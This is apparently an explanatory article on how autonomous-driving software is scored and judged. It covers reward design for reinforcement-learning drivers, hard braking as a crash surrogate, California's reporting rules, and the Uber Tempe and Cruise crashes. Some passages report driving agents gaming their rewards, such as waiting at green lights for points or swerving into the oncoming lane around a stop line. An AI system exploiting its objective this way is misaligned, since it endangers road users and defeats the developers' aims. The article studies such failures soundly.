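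Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from 2017 to 2020. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Some rewards favoured overtaking or steering straight, and one penalised having the turn signal on. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the thirteen in detail, and none of those separated the shaping from the real goal. The developers of one racing system acknowledged that their cars took poor racing lines because the reward kept the cars in the middle of the track.

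The reward for Roach, a widely used planner for CARLA, gives points for driving at a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Jaeger and colleagues found that some versions learned to wait at green lights because they would get points for standing still once the light turned red.

There is a safe form of shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The engineer gives every situation a value, called its potential, and pays out only the changes:

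`bonus = potential(after) - potential(before)`

If the potential rises as the car nears its destination, the car earns points for approaching and loses the same number for moving away, so driving in circles earns no net bonus. When every drive ends at the same potential, the bonuses add up to the same total for all drives from a given starting point, so they guide learning without changing which way of driving is best. A reward for each second near the lane centre could change which way is best. The formula needs a small correction when rewards are discounted.

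### The preference test and the indifference test

Knox and colleagues propose simple checks that anyone can run on a reward without training any software. In the preference test, the engineer takes two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculates which one scores higher. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the published rewards were described in enough detail for this test, and under seven of them the crash scored higher.

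Passing shows only that a certain crash is worse than no trip. The indifference test asks how high the risk of a crash can be before parking scores higher. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 100 points, parking earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 50 minus a penalty. With a penalty of 200, the crash scores −150. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking score the same when:

`p * 100 + (1 - p) * (-150) = 0`

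This gives p = 0.6. Out of ten trips, six cover 10 km each and four end in a crash after 5 km, for a total of 80 km and four crashes. The break-even distance is 20 km per crash, so a car that crashes every 21 km would score better by driving than by staying parked.

When points build up evenly along the route and parking earns nothing, the break-even distance is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre, here 200/10, or 20 km. The penalty has to be 10 million to require a million kilometres per crash, and about 4 million to match the human drivers in the IIHS study, who had 4.06 crashes per million miles.

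None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the most cautious reward scored driving above staying parked when the car crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated such a driver would. The rewards came from research projects in simulators, one of them a racing game, and nobody intended to use the results on the road. The audit is still useful as history because it shows that designers can fail to notice how far a reward is from any defensible standard.

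The break-even distance is also only a minimum. Even if the penalty is small, a car that follows the objective well will avoid any crash it can avoid without losing points elsewhere. The size of the penalty matters when avoiding a crash does lose points. Suppose that slowing down outside a school loses 0.1 points for the added travel time. With a penalty of 200 points, slowing down is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 2,000, while with a penalty of 10 million the threshold is 1 in 100 million.

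### Where the penalty could come from

No safety standard defines a reward term, so engineers can't look up a value for one. Abouelazm and colleagues found no usable standard for progress or comfort either. The existing comfort standard covers vibration of the passenger's spine.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which makes weights unnecessary. For deaths, governments already use a value of statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. That was the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020.

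If the discomfort of a hard stop is valued at $1, braking hard is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk of death by more than 1 in 11.6 million. In the first case, even a 5% risk of killing the pedestrian would count as a cost of $580,000. In the second, the slower impact costs less because it is less likely to kill. Pricing the outcomes in money therefore gives sensible results in both cases, provided the engineer also prices injuries.

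Under the indifference test, if a 10 km trip is worth $20, driving breaks even with parking at one death per 5.8 million km, about twenty times the US average death rate. The test should compare the automated car with a human driver instead of with parking, since that is how most passengers would otherwise travel. A more dangerous automated car would then have to save a good deal of money to come out ahead. A monetary total also doesn't account for who bears the risk, so it would permit shifting risk from passengers to pedestrians, which Koopman and Widen reject.

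Another approach is to learn the reward from people. In the usual method, judges watch pairs of clips and pick the better drive, and software then fits a reward R to their choices:

`P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) - R(A)))`

How such a reward balances comfort against avoiding a collision depends on which clips the judges saw. If no clip contains a collision, the judges' choices give little information about how bad one is. A hard stop for a pedestrian also looks like bad driving if the pedestrian is hidden from the camera.

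A deeper problem is that near-unanimous choices show that a crash is much worse than parking, but not whether it outweighs three completed trips or a million. Suppose judges choose a completed trip over a parked car 90% of the time, and a parked car over a crash 99.9% of the time. The formula then puts the trip 2.2 points above parking and the crash 6.9 points below it, so driving scores better than parking as long as the car completes more than about three trips per crash. The judges would be horrified by that crash rate. Asking people to choose between risks would help, for example between no trip and a trip with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, though people find such small probabilities hard to judge.

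Software can also learn from recordings of human driving, or from the body's reactions, as in McDuff and Kapoor's experiment with the pulse. Several recent systems use human driving to correct self-play, in which many copies of the software learn by driving among one another. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions". *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. This reward measures resemblance to human driving, and because recorded drivers rarely crash, it provides little direct evidence about what to do when a crash is close.

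Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the correct one, though the preference and indifference tests can still detect a bad reward.

### Why a very large penalty stalls learning

A crash penalty of 10 million points, even if it is the right size, can prevent software from learning to drive if it is used in training. Suppose half-trained software crashes once per 1,000 km. It has a 1% chance of crashing on a 10 km trip, so the average trip scores about −100,000, while parking scores 0. Halving the crash rate would be real progress, but the average would still be about −50,000. The software therefore learns to stay parked and gains no driving experience from which to improve.

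Even good software would be hard to train this way. At one crash per million kilometres, about 90% of batches of 10,000 trips contain no crash, and the average trip in them scores 100. A batch with one crash averages −900. This variation makes it hard to tell whether the software's latest change made driving safer or the batch avoided a crash by chance. It also obscures differences in points for comfort or clearance.

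Knox and colleagues propose two remedies. Developers can start with software that already drives fairly well, or they can start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The second remedy is a form of shaping, but it is temporary, so the final objective is the intended one.

Jaeger and colleagues avoid large penalties. Their reward is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by factors for speeding, discomfort and other lesser faults. A collision ends the drive, so the car loses the reward it could still have earned and a further 1 point. They keep this extra penalty small so that the software doesn't learn early in training not to set off. The simpler reward also worked better with large batches of experience. On a CARLA benchmark scored from 0 to 100, quadrupling the batch size raised their score from 21 to 38, while the score with Roach's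 more complex reward fell from 34 to 2.

Gigaflow, the self-play system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, gives each simulated driver a different collision penalty, which the software receives as an input. The software therefore learns from both reckless and cautious driving, and engineers choose a cautious setting when they use it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the objective's weights during training and fixes them afterwards.

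Developers can also leave the strictest requirements out of the reward and use a monitor to check the planner's choices against them while the car drives.

### Rewards published in 2025 and 2026

Several recent publications give enough numbers to apply both tests. The table assumes that any crash happens at 50 km/h and leaves out small terms for comfort and lane position. For Gigaflow, the table uses the cautious setting and a trip with four goals. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The table uses their full penalties and eight waypoints. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for arriving, subtracts 0.75 for a collision and lets the car drive on afterwards.

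| Reward | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Parked | Break-even distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 4 | −2.4 | 0 | 1.1 trip lengths per crash |
| Sisask and colleagues | 2 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.2 trip lengths per crash |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 1 | 0.25, if the car still arrives | 0 | None (driving wins even with a crash on every trip) |
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA | 100 | 49 | 0 | None (driving wins even with a crash on every trip) |
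| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan | 100 | 49.6 | 60 | 0.8 scene lengths per crash |

Three of the five pass the preference test. The nuPlan version passes because Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every moment without a crash, after finding that their software drove too aggressively in nuPlan's 15-second scenes. None comes close to passing the indifference test at a human standard. In Sisask and colleagues' work, where trips last about 40 seconds, the break-even distance is roughly 660 metres, while human drivers in the IIHS study covered about 400,000 km per crash.

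The trained software drives much better than one would expect from these numbers. In simulation, Gigaflow's cautious drivers averaged 3 million km between incidents, counting both collisions and leaving the road. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the software on 44,097 scenes based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions, and they judged that only five were both avoidable and its own fault. Most crashes in these simulators can be avoided without losing much progress, so a small penalty is enough to teach the software to avoid them.

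This is the best argument against giving the indifference test too much importance, because developers can train with a lenient reward and judge the result separately. But the 3 million km come from traffic made up of copies of the same software, and other developers may not get the same result from a similar reward. Sisask and colleagues' models, which were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on a different map, scored about 30 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93. The test also still matters wherever driving cautiously takes longer, as it does outside a school.

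Comfort can still conflict with safety in these rewards. Sisask and colleagues subtract up to 0.01 points for every tenth of a second in which acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². A stop from 50 km/h at 4 m/s², the hardest braking their software can choose, loses 0.35 points, and hitting another vehicle at 50 km/h loses 2.4. On these two penalties alone, the hard stop scores better only when the risk of a collision without it is above about 15%. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) changes the weights when the passenger asks for a different style, and its comfort mode subtracts the square of the jerk. If the jerk is in m/s³, braking that builds up at 20 m/s³ loses 400 points in a single step, so the collision penalty has to be far larger than that.

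Reward shaping also remains in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still penalises distance from the lane centre. Jaeger and colleagues set out to reward only what the car achieves, but their software ignored lanes, so they reduce the reward for progress to zero as the car nears a lane marking. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) includes a penalty of 0.1 whenever time to collision falls below a threshold that varies between 0 and 10 seconds during training.

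A combined objective can also have loopholes. Sisask and colleagues penalise a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but in their simulator, CARLA, the line spans only the lane that enters the junction. They reviewed 110 red-light violations by one of their models, and in about 16% of them the car had moved into the oncoming lane to get around the line. Neither the preference test nor the indifference test would have revealed this, because both rest on the assumption that the car drives normally until it crashes.

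These rewards also measure harm crudely. Gigaflow's collision penalty is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a vehicle. In the cautious setting, it rises by only a third between 10 and 50 km/h, although the impact energy rises 25-fold. A developer who trains software on such a reward needs a second, stricter objective for evaluating the software, which counts injuries and has not been adjusted to make learning easier.

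## Testing whether a measure tracks harm

Every limit and penalty described so far is based on the assumption that a better score means fewer injuries. Researchers can test this by comparing a measure with crash records. Much of the recent work concerns hard-braking events, moments when a car's deceleration passes a set threshold, because ordinary cars and phones already record them in huge numbers. The drivers in this research are human, so engineers have to consider how far the results apply to automated cars.

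### How to run the test

1. Choose the harm. Police-reported crashes are plentiful, but many injure nobody, so a measure that predicts them may not predict deaths.
2. Choose the unit, which can be a stretch of road, a driver, a fleet or a version of the software. The result applies only to that kind of unit.
3. Choose the exposure, usually miles driven. A busy road has more crashes and more hard braking than a quiet one simply because more cars use it, so the test has to compare rates.
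4. Check whether units with more of the measure also have more of the harm, after allowing for other differences between them.
5. Ask whether the measure and the harm share a cause. Tailgating, for example, leads to both hard braking and crashes. At a traffic light with a short yellow phase, drivers might brake hard all day with few crashes.

The statistician Feng Guo and colleagues proposed the last two steps for deciding whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes in studies of distracted drivers. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) note in *From Lagging to Leading* that researchers have mostly relied on the correlation, because working out causes takes expert knowledge and detailed crash investigations.

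### Braking and crashes in California and Virginia

Li and colleagues, from Google Research and three universities, ran the test on road segments. Their braking data came from Android Auto, which runs phone apps on a car's screen. They calculated deceleration from the wheel speeds of cars whose drivers were using navigation, then divided the number of hard-braking events on each segment by the miles these cars had driven there. Their crash data came from ten years of police reports. The analysis covered about 100,000 segments with 1.3 million crashes in California, and about 66,000 segments with 430,000 crashes in Virginia.

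The paper describes the braking threshold only as "predefined", but *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, a post by two of the researchers (Arora and Li, 2026), gives it as 3 m/s². That is below nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s², so a planner could brake "hard" at every red light and still pass nuPlan's braking check.

Hard-braking events turned up on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did. The average rates show how much more common they are:

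| Road type | Hard-braking events per 1,000 miles, California | The same, Virginia | Crashes per million miles, California | The same, Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 30 | 20 | 7.54 | 6.82 |
| Arterial roads | 30 | 30 | 7.03 | 8.14 |
| Highways with ordinary junctions | 20 | 2 | 6.20 | 6.44 |
| Controlled-access highways | 3 | 3 | 5.07 | 2.11 |

On Californian local roads, drivers braked hard about once every 33 miles and crashed about once every 133,000 miles, or roughly 4,000 hard-braking events per crash. A highway agency can therefore learn something about a quiet road from hard braking in weeks instead of years.

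Braking is a poor guide to the difference between types of road, however. In California it was ten times as common on local roads as on controlled-access highways, but crashes were only one and a half times as common. In Virginia, highways with ordinary junctions had the least hard braking of all, but three times the crash rate of controlled-access highways. (Virginia's figure of 2 may be a misprint, since California's is 20.)

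Li and colleagues therefore used a model that allows for road type and other features:

`expected_crashes = vehicle_miles * exp(b0 + b1*log(braking_rate) + b2*ramp + ...)`

The remaining terms cover the road type, the number of lanes, changes in that number and how much the road turns. The model is a negative binomial regression, which is standard for crash counts because they vary more than a simple random process would produce.

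### How strong the link is

Under this formula, multiplying the braking rate by k multiplies the expected crashes by k to the power b1. The researchers estimated b1 at 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. For two segments that are otherwise alike, this means:

| Difference in hard braking | More crashes, Virginia | More crashes, California |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 17% | 1% |
| 10 times as much | 70% | 5% |
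| 70 times as much | 166% | 9% |

These percentages assume that the researchers used the natural logarithm of the rate without rescaling it, which the paper doesn't specify. With base-10 logarithms, the percentages for doubling the rate would be 7% in Virginia and 0.6% in California. The paper also doesn't explain how the model treats segments with no hard braking, where the logarithm is undefined.

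Both associations are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments, even a very weak association is easy to tell apart from chance. Li and colleagues call the relationship "strong and direct", which fits Virginia much better than California. They suggest that the states differ in traffic, infrastructure and driving habits, but they don't test these explanations, so an agency in a third state can't know which figure would apply there.

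The coefficients are small partly because of the other terms in the model. Ramps make drivers brake, so including ramps leaves less of the variation in crashes for braking to explain. When the researchers sorted the segments of each road type into ten groups by braking rate, the average crash rate rose with the braking rate in both states. Hard-braking data can therefore help an agency find dangerous roads, even where the data add little to what a map shows.

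The researchers' main example is a merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, where traffic from Highway 880 joins Highway 101 about 100 metres from an off-ramp. The merge had more than 80 crashes in ten years and roughly 70 times the average rate of hard braking on Californian freeways. By the Californian coefficient, that much extra braking is associated with only 9% more crashes, whereas a ramp is associated with about 3.5 times as many. The researchers also seem to have picked the site because of its crashes, so it can't show how often a search for heavy braking would lead an agency to a dangerous road.

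Timing is another weakness, because the braking data cover only September 2025 while the crashes go back ten years. The researchers also estimated traffic for the whole period from two recent months. They acknowledge that the mismatch limits their finding to things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. They also present hard braking as a "leading" measure, meaning it gives warning before crashes happen. Showing that would require braking data from one period and crash data from a later one.

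### When braking prevents the crash

More hard braking could also go with fewer crashes, because braking hard can prevent a crash. In the models from a Salt Lake City research project, harsh braking was associated with fewer expected crashes. The explanation offered was that the braking had resolved conflicts between road users before they collided.

*Application of Connected Vehicle Data to Assess Safety on Roadways* (2023) used data that carmakers collect from customers' cars to count harsh braking at 60 intersections and on 30 road segments over three separate months. It defined harsh braking by jerk instead of deceleration and tried about twenty thresholds, from 0.15 to 3.2 m/s³.

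This is weaker evidence than the Google study. The 60 intersections were those with the most crashes out of 370, so the sample contains few safe ones for comparison, and none had more than six crashes in a month. The cars reported their movement only once every three seconds, which means that a jolt lasting half a second would usually fall between two reports. The researchers also tried many combinations of thresholds, variables and statistical methods and kept the best-performing models, which makes chance findings more likely. The negative association may therefore not hold elsewhere, but the explanation for it is sound, as an invented example shows:

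| Situation | Conflicts | Resolved by hard braking | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| Twice as many conflicts | 2,000 | 1,998 | 2 |
| Same conflicts, braking fails more often | 1,000 | 995 | 5 |

Hard braking and crashes rise together when roads differ mainly in how many conflicts they produce. But if roads differ mainly in how often braking prevents a crash, perhaps because some are slippery or have poor visibility, a road with slightly less hard braking can have five times the crashes. The count of hard-braking events reflects both differences, so its correlation with crashes depends on which one dominates in the sample.

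On busy highways, the number of conflicts probably dominates. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) compared about 45,000 police-reported crashes on New Jersey interstates with braking data from the same six months, which avoids the Google study's mismatch in time. Each additional harsh-braking event on a one-mile segment was associated with about 1% more expected crashes. The threshold for harsh braking was only 0.2 g, or 1.8 m/s², which is unhurried braking, but on an interstate even that may indicate a queue or a difficult merge. Because both measures are counts, part of the association may exist because busy segments have more of both, unless the model fully accounts for traffic.

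Staff at the Federal Highway Administration, the US road agency, have asked for research into when hard braking can be trusted as a measure. Their proposal, *Assessing the Reliability of Hard Braking and Other Vehicle-Based Metrics* (TransportationOps, 2025), warns that hard braking may not be valid in all conditions and names sight distance, speed and roadworks among the factors that could matter. It is listed as "not funded".

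### From roads to drivers

A measure that ranks roads correctly may still misjudge drivers, because they use different roads. In California, a person who drives only on local roads would record about ten times as many hard-braking events per mile as an equally careful person who drives only on controlled-access highways. A commuter who passes the Highway 101 merge every day would look reckless compared with a neighbour who avoids it. Arora and Li say their results don't support conclusions about how risky a person's driving is, independent of where they drive.

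Evidence about drivers has to come from following them, which naturalistic driving studies do by recording volunteers in their own cars. Virginia Tech's *Driver safety at forefront of VTTI research on hard-braking* describes an analysis of more than a million hours of driving from SHRP2, the study that also supplied the near-crashes for testing the UN's driver models. Guo and his colleagues found that hard braking was more useful than rapid starts for identifying high-risk drivers.

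They also found that the best threshold depends on the decision it is used for. An insurer looking for the riskiest 1% of drivers may need a different threshold from one looking for the riskiest 10%. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains its draft rules for automated vehicles, cites this work's finding that a threshold of 0.47 g (4.6 m/s²) identified the most problem drivers. That is about one and a half times the threshold Google used for roads, but neither is wrong because they serve different purposes.

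In human drivers, hard braking and crashes also plausibly share a cause. A driver who notices hazards late has to brake hard when there is still room to stop, and crashes when there isn't. The DMV quotes a 2023 study in which Feng and colleagues write that a hard-braking event typically indicates "a shortfall in reaction time". The Federal Highway Administration's proposal also cites research in which drivers who were worse at noticing hazards braked hard more often.

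### From human drivers to software

An automated car doesn't look at a phone or get tired, so this shared cause doesn't directly apply to it. Its software may brake hard because another driver cut in, the sensors detected something late, or the software reacted to an object that wasn't there. Late detection could also cause crashes, so hard braking might still be a useful warning sign. But measuring how strongly hard braking is linked to crashes would require data on automated cars.

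Hard braking can also cause a crash. The US road safety regulator investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after complaints about inappropriate hard braking followed by rear-end collisions. The regulator closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The same briefing cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

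Hard braking becomes an even less reliable measure of safety once a developer tunes software to do less of it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The Virginia coefficient compares different roads, so it doesn't predict that halving a car's hard braking on the same road will cut crashes by 15%. If the software brakes hard less often because it reacts to fewer hazards, it moves from the first row of the invented table to the third. Hard braking falls by 0.4%, which counts as an improvement, while crashes rise fivefold.

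A direct test would compare hard braking with crashes across automated fleets or software versions, but crashes are scarce. Companies testing in California drove a little over 9 million miles in automated mode in the year to November 2025, according to the State Assembly. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, the rate that the insurers' institute IIHS calculated for Waymo's driverless cars, that distance would produce about 12 crashes. That would be too few for a useful comparison between the 36 companies that hold permits for testing with a driver.

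A large operator can test a measure better because it can compare successive versions of its own software. It could estimate the link between braking and crashes from past versions, use that estimate to predict the next version's crash rate, and check the prediction. Each version changes how the car brakes, so the operator may need to re-estimate the link each time. It can also keep the measure it uses for evaluation out of the training objective, so that training doesn't directly reward the software for exploiting that measure.

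### Why California dropped disengagement reports

Regulators face the same question when they decide what companies must report. For about a decade, the best-known measure of automated cars in California was disengagements, when a car leaves automated mode, often because a test driver takes over. The DMV's 2025 draft rules would have kept these reports and made them monthly, but the final rules of April 2026 dropped them.

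California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Test drivers often take over for routine reasons or as a precaution. Disengagement counts fail the shared-cause test because a company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements and may have fewer crashes. Judging companies by these counts could reward a company for letting its drivers intervene later.

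The argument is convincing, though the DMV took it largely from industry comments and doesn't support it by comparing disengagements with crashes. Under the replacement rules, companies must report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, defined as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. If the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist, and the test driver brakes just in time, a company might decide that nothing malfunctioned. The kind of near miss a regulator would most want to know about may then go unreported.

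Companies report immobilisations of driverless cars, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away. They also report their monthly mileage, so the counts can be turned into rates per mile.

### What counts as a braking event

The new rules also require reports of hard braking. Under the adopted text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, an event must be reported if the system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, the car slows by at least 3 m/s (11 km/h), and the road's speed limit is 35 mph or higher. On such a road, braking at 6 m/s² for half a second meets the threshold because the car slows by exactly 3 m/s.

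The 2025 draft applied a threshold of 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s², with a loss of 7 mph within one second, on any public road. The deceleration threshold is almost the same, so the larger change is the restriction to faster roads. The DMV explains that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on those roads, and that the earlier rule could have led companies to report too many "benign safety maneuvers" and misled the public. The research behind the draft threshold concerned human drivers. It included the SHRP2 analysis, a review that found thresholds clustered around 0.5 g for cars in towns, and an insurer's finding that customers who frequently brake hard have more accidents.

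The restriction excludes braking on slower streets. The Santa Monica street where a Waymo car braked for a nine-year-old girl had a limit of 25 mph, so an identical stop by a test vehicle would not be reportable. The restriction also makes braking rates hard to compare, because companies report their total miles without separating out those on faster roads. Suppose two fleets each have one braking event per 1,000 miles on faster roads, but one does 20% of its driving there and the other 80%. Dividing events by total miles gives 0.2 and 0.8 per 1,000 miles, a fourfold difference even though both fleets brake at the same rate on those roads.

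The requirement applies only to vehicles with a testing permit, according to the State Assembly's briefing. Waymo's commercial service, which by the same account drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, doesn't have to file braking reports, so the rule leaves out the largest source of data for checking the measure against crashes.

### Why the reports include context as well as force

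Measuring force alone can make the safer car look worse. In the example of a pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, braking at 4.9 m/s² stops the car with about 30 centimetres to spare and requires no report. Braking at 8 m/s² stops it 8 metres short of the pedestrian, but must be reported if the road has a 35 mph limit.

California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) therefore asks for more than the force. For each event, the company enters:

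- the date, time, location, vehicle and type of permit
- the type of object that triggered the braking, with "no recognized object" as one option
- the range, meaning the distance to that object when it triggered the braking
- the closing rate, meaning how fast the gap was shrinking at that moment
- the total loss of speed
- the highest braking rate, averaged over half a second.

From the range and closing rate, an analyst can estimate how much braking the situation required, assuming the object kept a steady speed:

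`braking_needed = closing_rate^2 / (2 * range)`

Four invented reports show what this adds:

| Object | Range | Closing rate | Highest braking rate | Braking needed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 20 m | 13.9 m/s | 8.0 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² | A necessary stop |
| Pedestrian | 10 m | 13.9 m/s | 8.0 m/s² | 9.7 m/s² | Too late to stop in time |
| Car ahead | 60 m | 5 m/s | 6.0 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | An overreaction, unless the car ahead was braking |
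| No recognized object | – | – | 7.0 m/s² | – | A false alarm |

A plain count would treat all four the same. With the context, the DMV can track false alarms separately, and these are more clearly connected to rear-end collisions than hard braking in general. The coordinates are precise to about 11 metres, so an analyst with data like Google's could also check how often human drivers brake hard at the same spot. That would help to show whether the hard braking was due to a difficult road or to the car's poor driving.

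The template still has no field for a vehicle behind, although that is where a needless stop does most of its harm. The range is measured from the moment the object triggered the braking, so a short range could mean that a pedestrian stepped out suddenly or that the software took too long to detect someone in plain view. An earlier draft would have required companies applying for driverless permits to explain the cause of each event. The DMV removed this requirement because the reviews take a lot of manual work, but it can still request details of particular incidents.

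The largest omission is a car's failure to brake for a pedestrian, which no braking report could record. If the car misses the pedestrian by luck, there is no crash report either.

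## Cases where the measure and the harm came apart

A car can work exactly as its engineers specified and still hurt someone. It may do too little about a real danger, or react so strongly to a small or imaginary one that it causes an injury itself. In each case below, a simulation or the company's existing data could probably have exposed the problem sooner, though it is much easier to think of the right test after someone has been hurt.

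### Tempe: one second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator behind the wheel.

Uber worried that false alarms could make its unfinished software brake or swerve violently for no reason. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the fleet had already had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Uber's concern was reasonable, although the report doesn't include how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

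Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. It then held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the car could then still avoid the collision within both limits, it braked. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The design did not let it brake fully just to make a collision less severe.

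The car therefore did least when the danger was greatest. It could brake immediately for a hazard that required 6 m/s², but for one that required 8 m/s² it did not brake for a second and braked very little after that. The delay also reduced the car's chance of avoiding the collision within its limits, unless the hazard moved away or was a false alarm.

The table shows how the software classified the woman as the car approached. The last column gives the steady braking the car would have needed to stop before reaching her, calculated from its recorded speeds.

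| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Other | Not moving, outside the car's path | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Not moving, outside the car's path | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Not moving, outside the car's path | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Not moving, partly in the car's path | 6.9 m/s² |
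| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path (suppression begins) | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path (suppression ends) | More than any tyre can deliver |

Each time Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and with it the evidence that she was crossing the road. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When the sensors first detected her, the car could have stopped with braking that most passengers would hardly have found unusual. To stop within Uber's limits on both braking and jerk, it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, one second before the software recognised an emergency.

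By then the car couldn't avoid hitting her if she stayed in its path, but it could have hit her more slowly. It struck her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and it had slowed to that speed only because it was about to turn right at the next junction. Without the one-second delay, the software would have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, and under the same jerk limit of 5 m/s³ the impact speed would have been about 56 km/h. If the jerk limit had also been raised to 20 m/s³, as Uber later did, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. By Brian Tefft's estimates for pedestrians, that would have lowered the risk of death from about 40% to 10%.

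Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB also found that Uber had done too little to prevent such inattention, which is a typical effect of supervising automation. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequency, and this left the operator as the only backup.

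Uber had limited needless harsh braking in a way that made the opposite error, braking too little for a real hazard, worse. Engineers could have found this by simulating increasingly urgent hazards and plotting the braking the car applied against the braking it needed. The applied braking would have risen to the limit and then dropped almost to zero. Uber could also have reviewed every recorded case of action suppression, counted how many involved a real hazard, and checked how quickly the operator had responded.

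After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and kept each object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while the car drove itself. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software, it found that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

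### San Francisco: pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) submitted both reports to the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out.

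According to Exponent, the car's software chose a response based on what the car had hit and which side had taken the impact. In this crash, it should have made an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the lidar sensors that supplied the woman's position could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side collision and chose the less severe response of pulling over in the outermost lane.

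Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location as a stopping place. After pausing for less than a tenth of a second, the car set off again and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). One of its side cameras captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them. The dragging ended when the software detected that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, treated this as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop.

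The software used the car's location as a proxy for low risk. Leaving traffic is often safer, but the software had just detected a collision with something other than a vehicle, which it always treated as a person, and it had no location for that person. The car moved when it should have stayed still. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

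The earlier objection to the term "minimal risk condition" was that a car can satisfy it too easily by stopping in a live lane. In this case, stopping in the lane was much safer than trying to reach a better place. An engineer therefore has to compare the risk of the whole manoeuvre with the risk of staying put, not just the risks at the two end positions.

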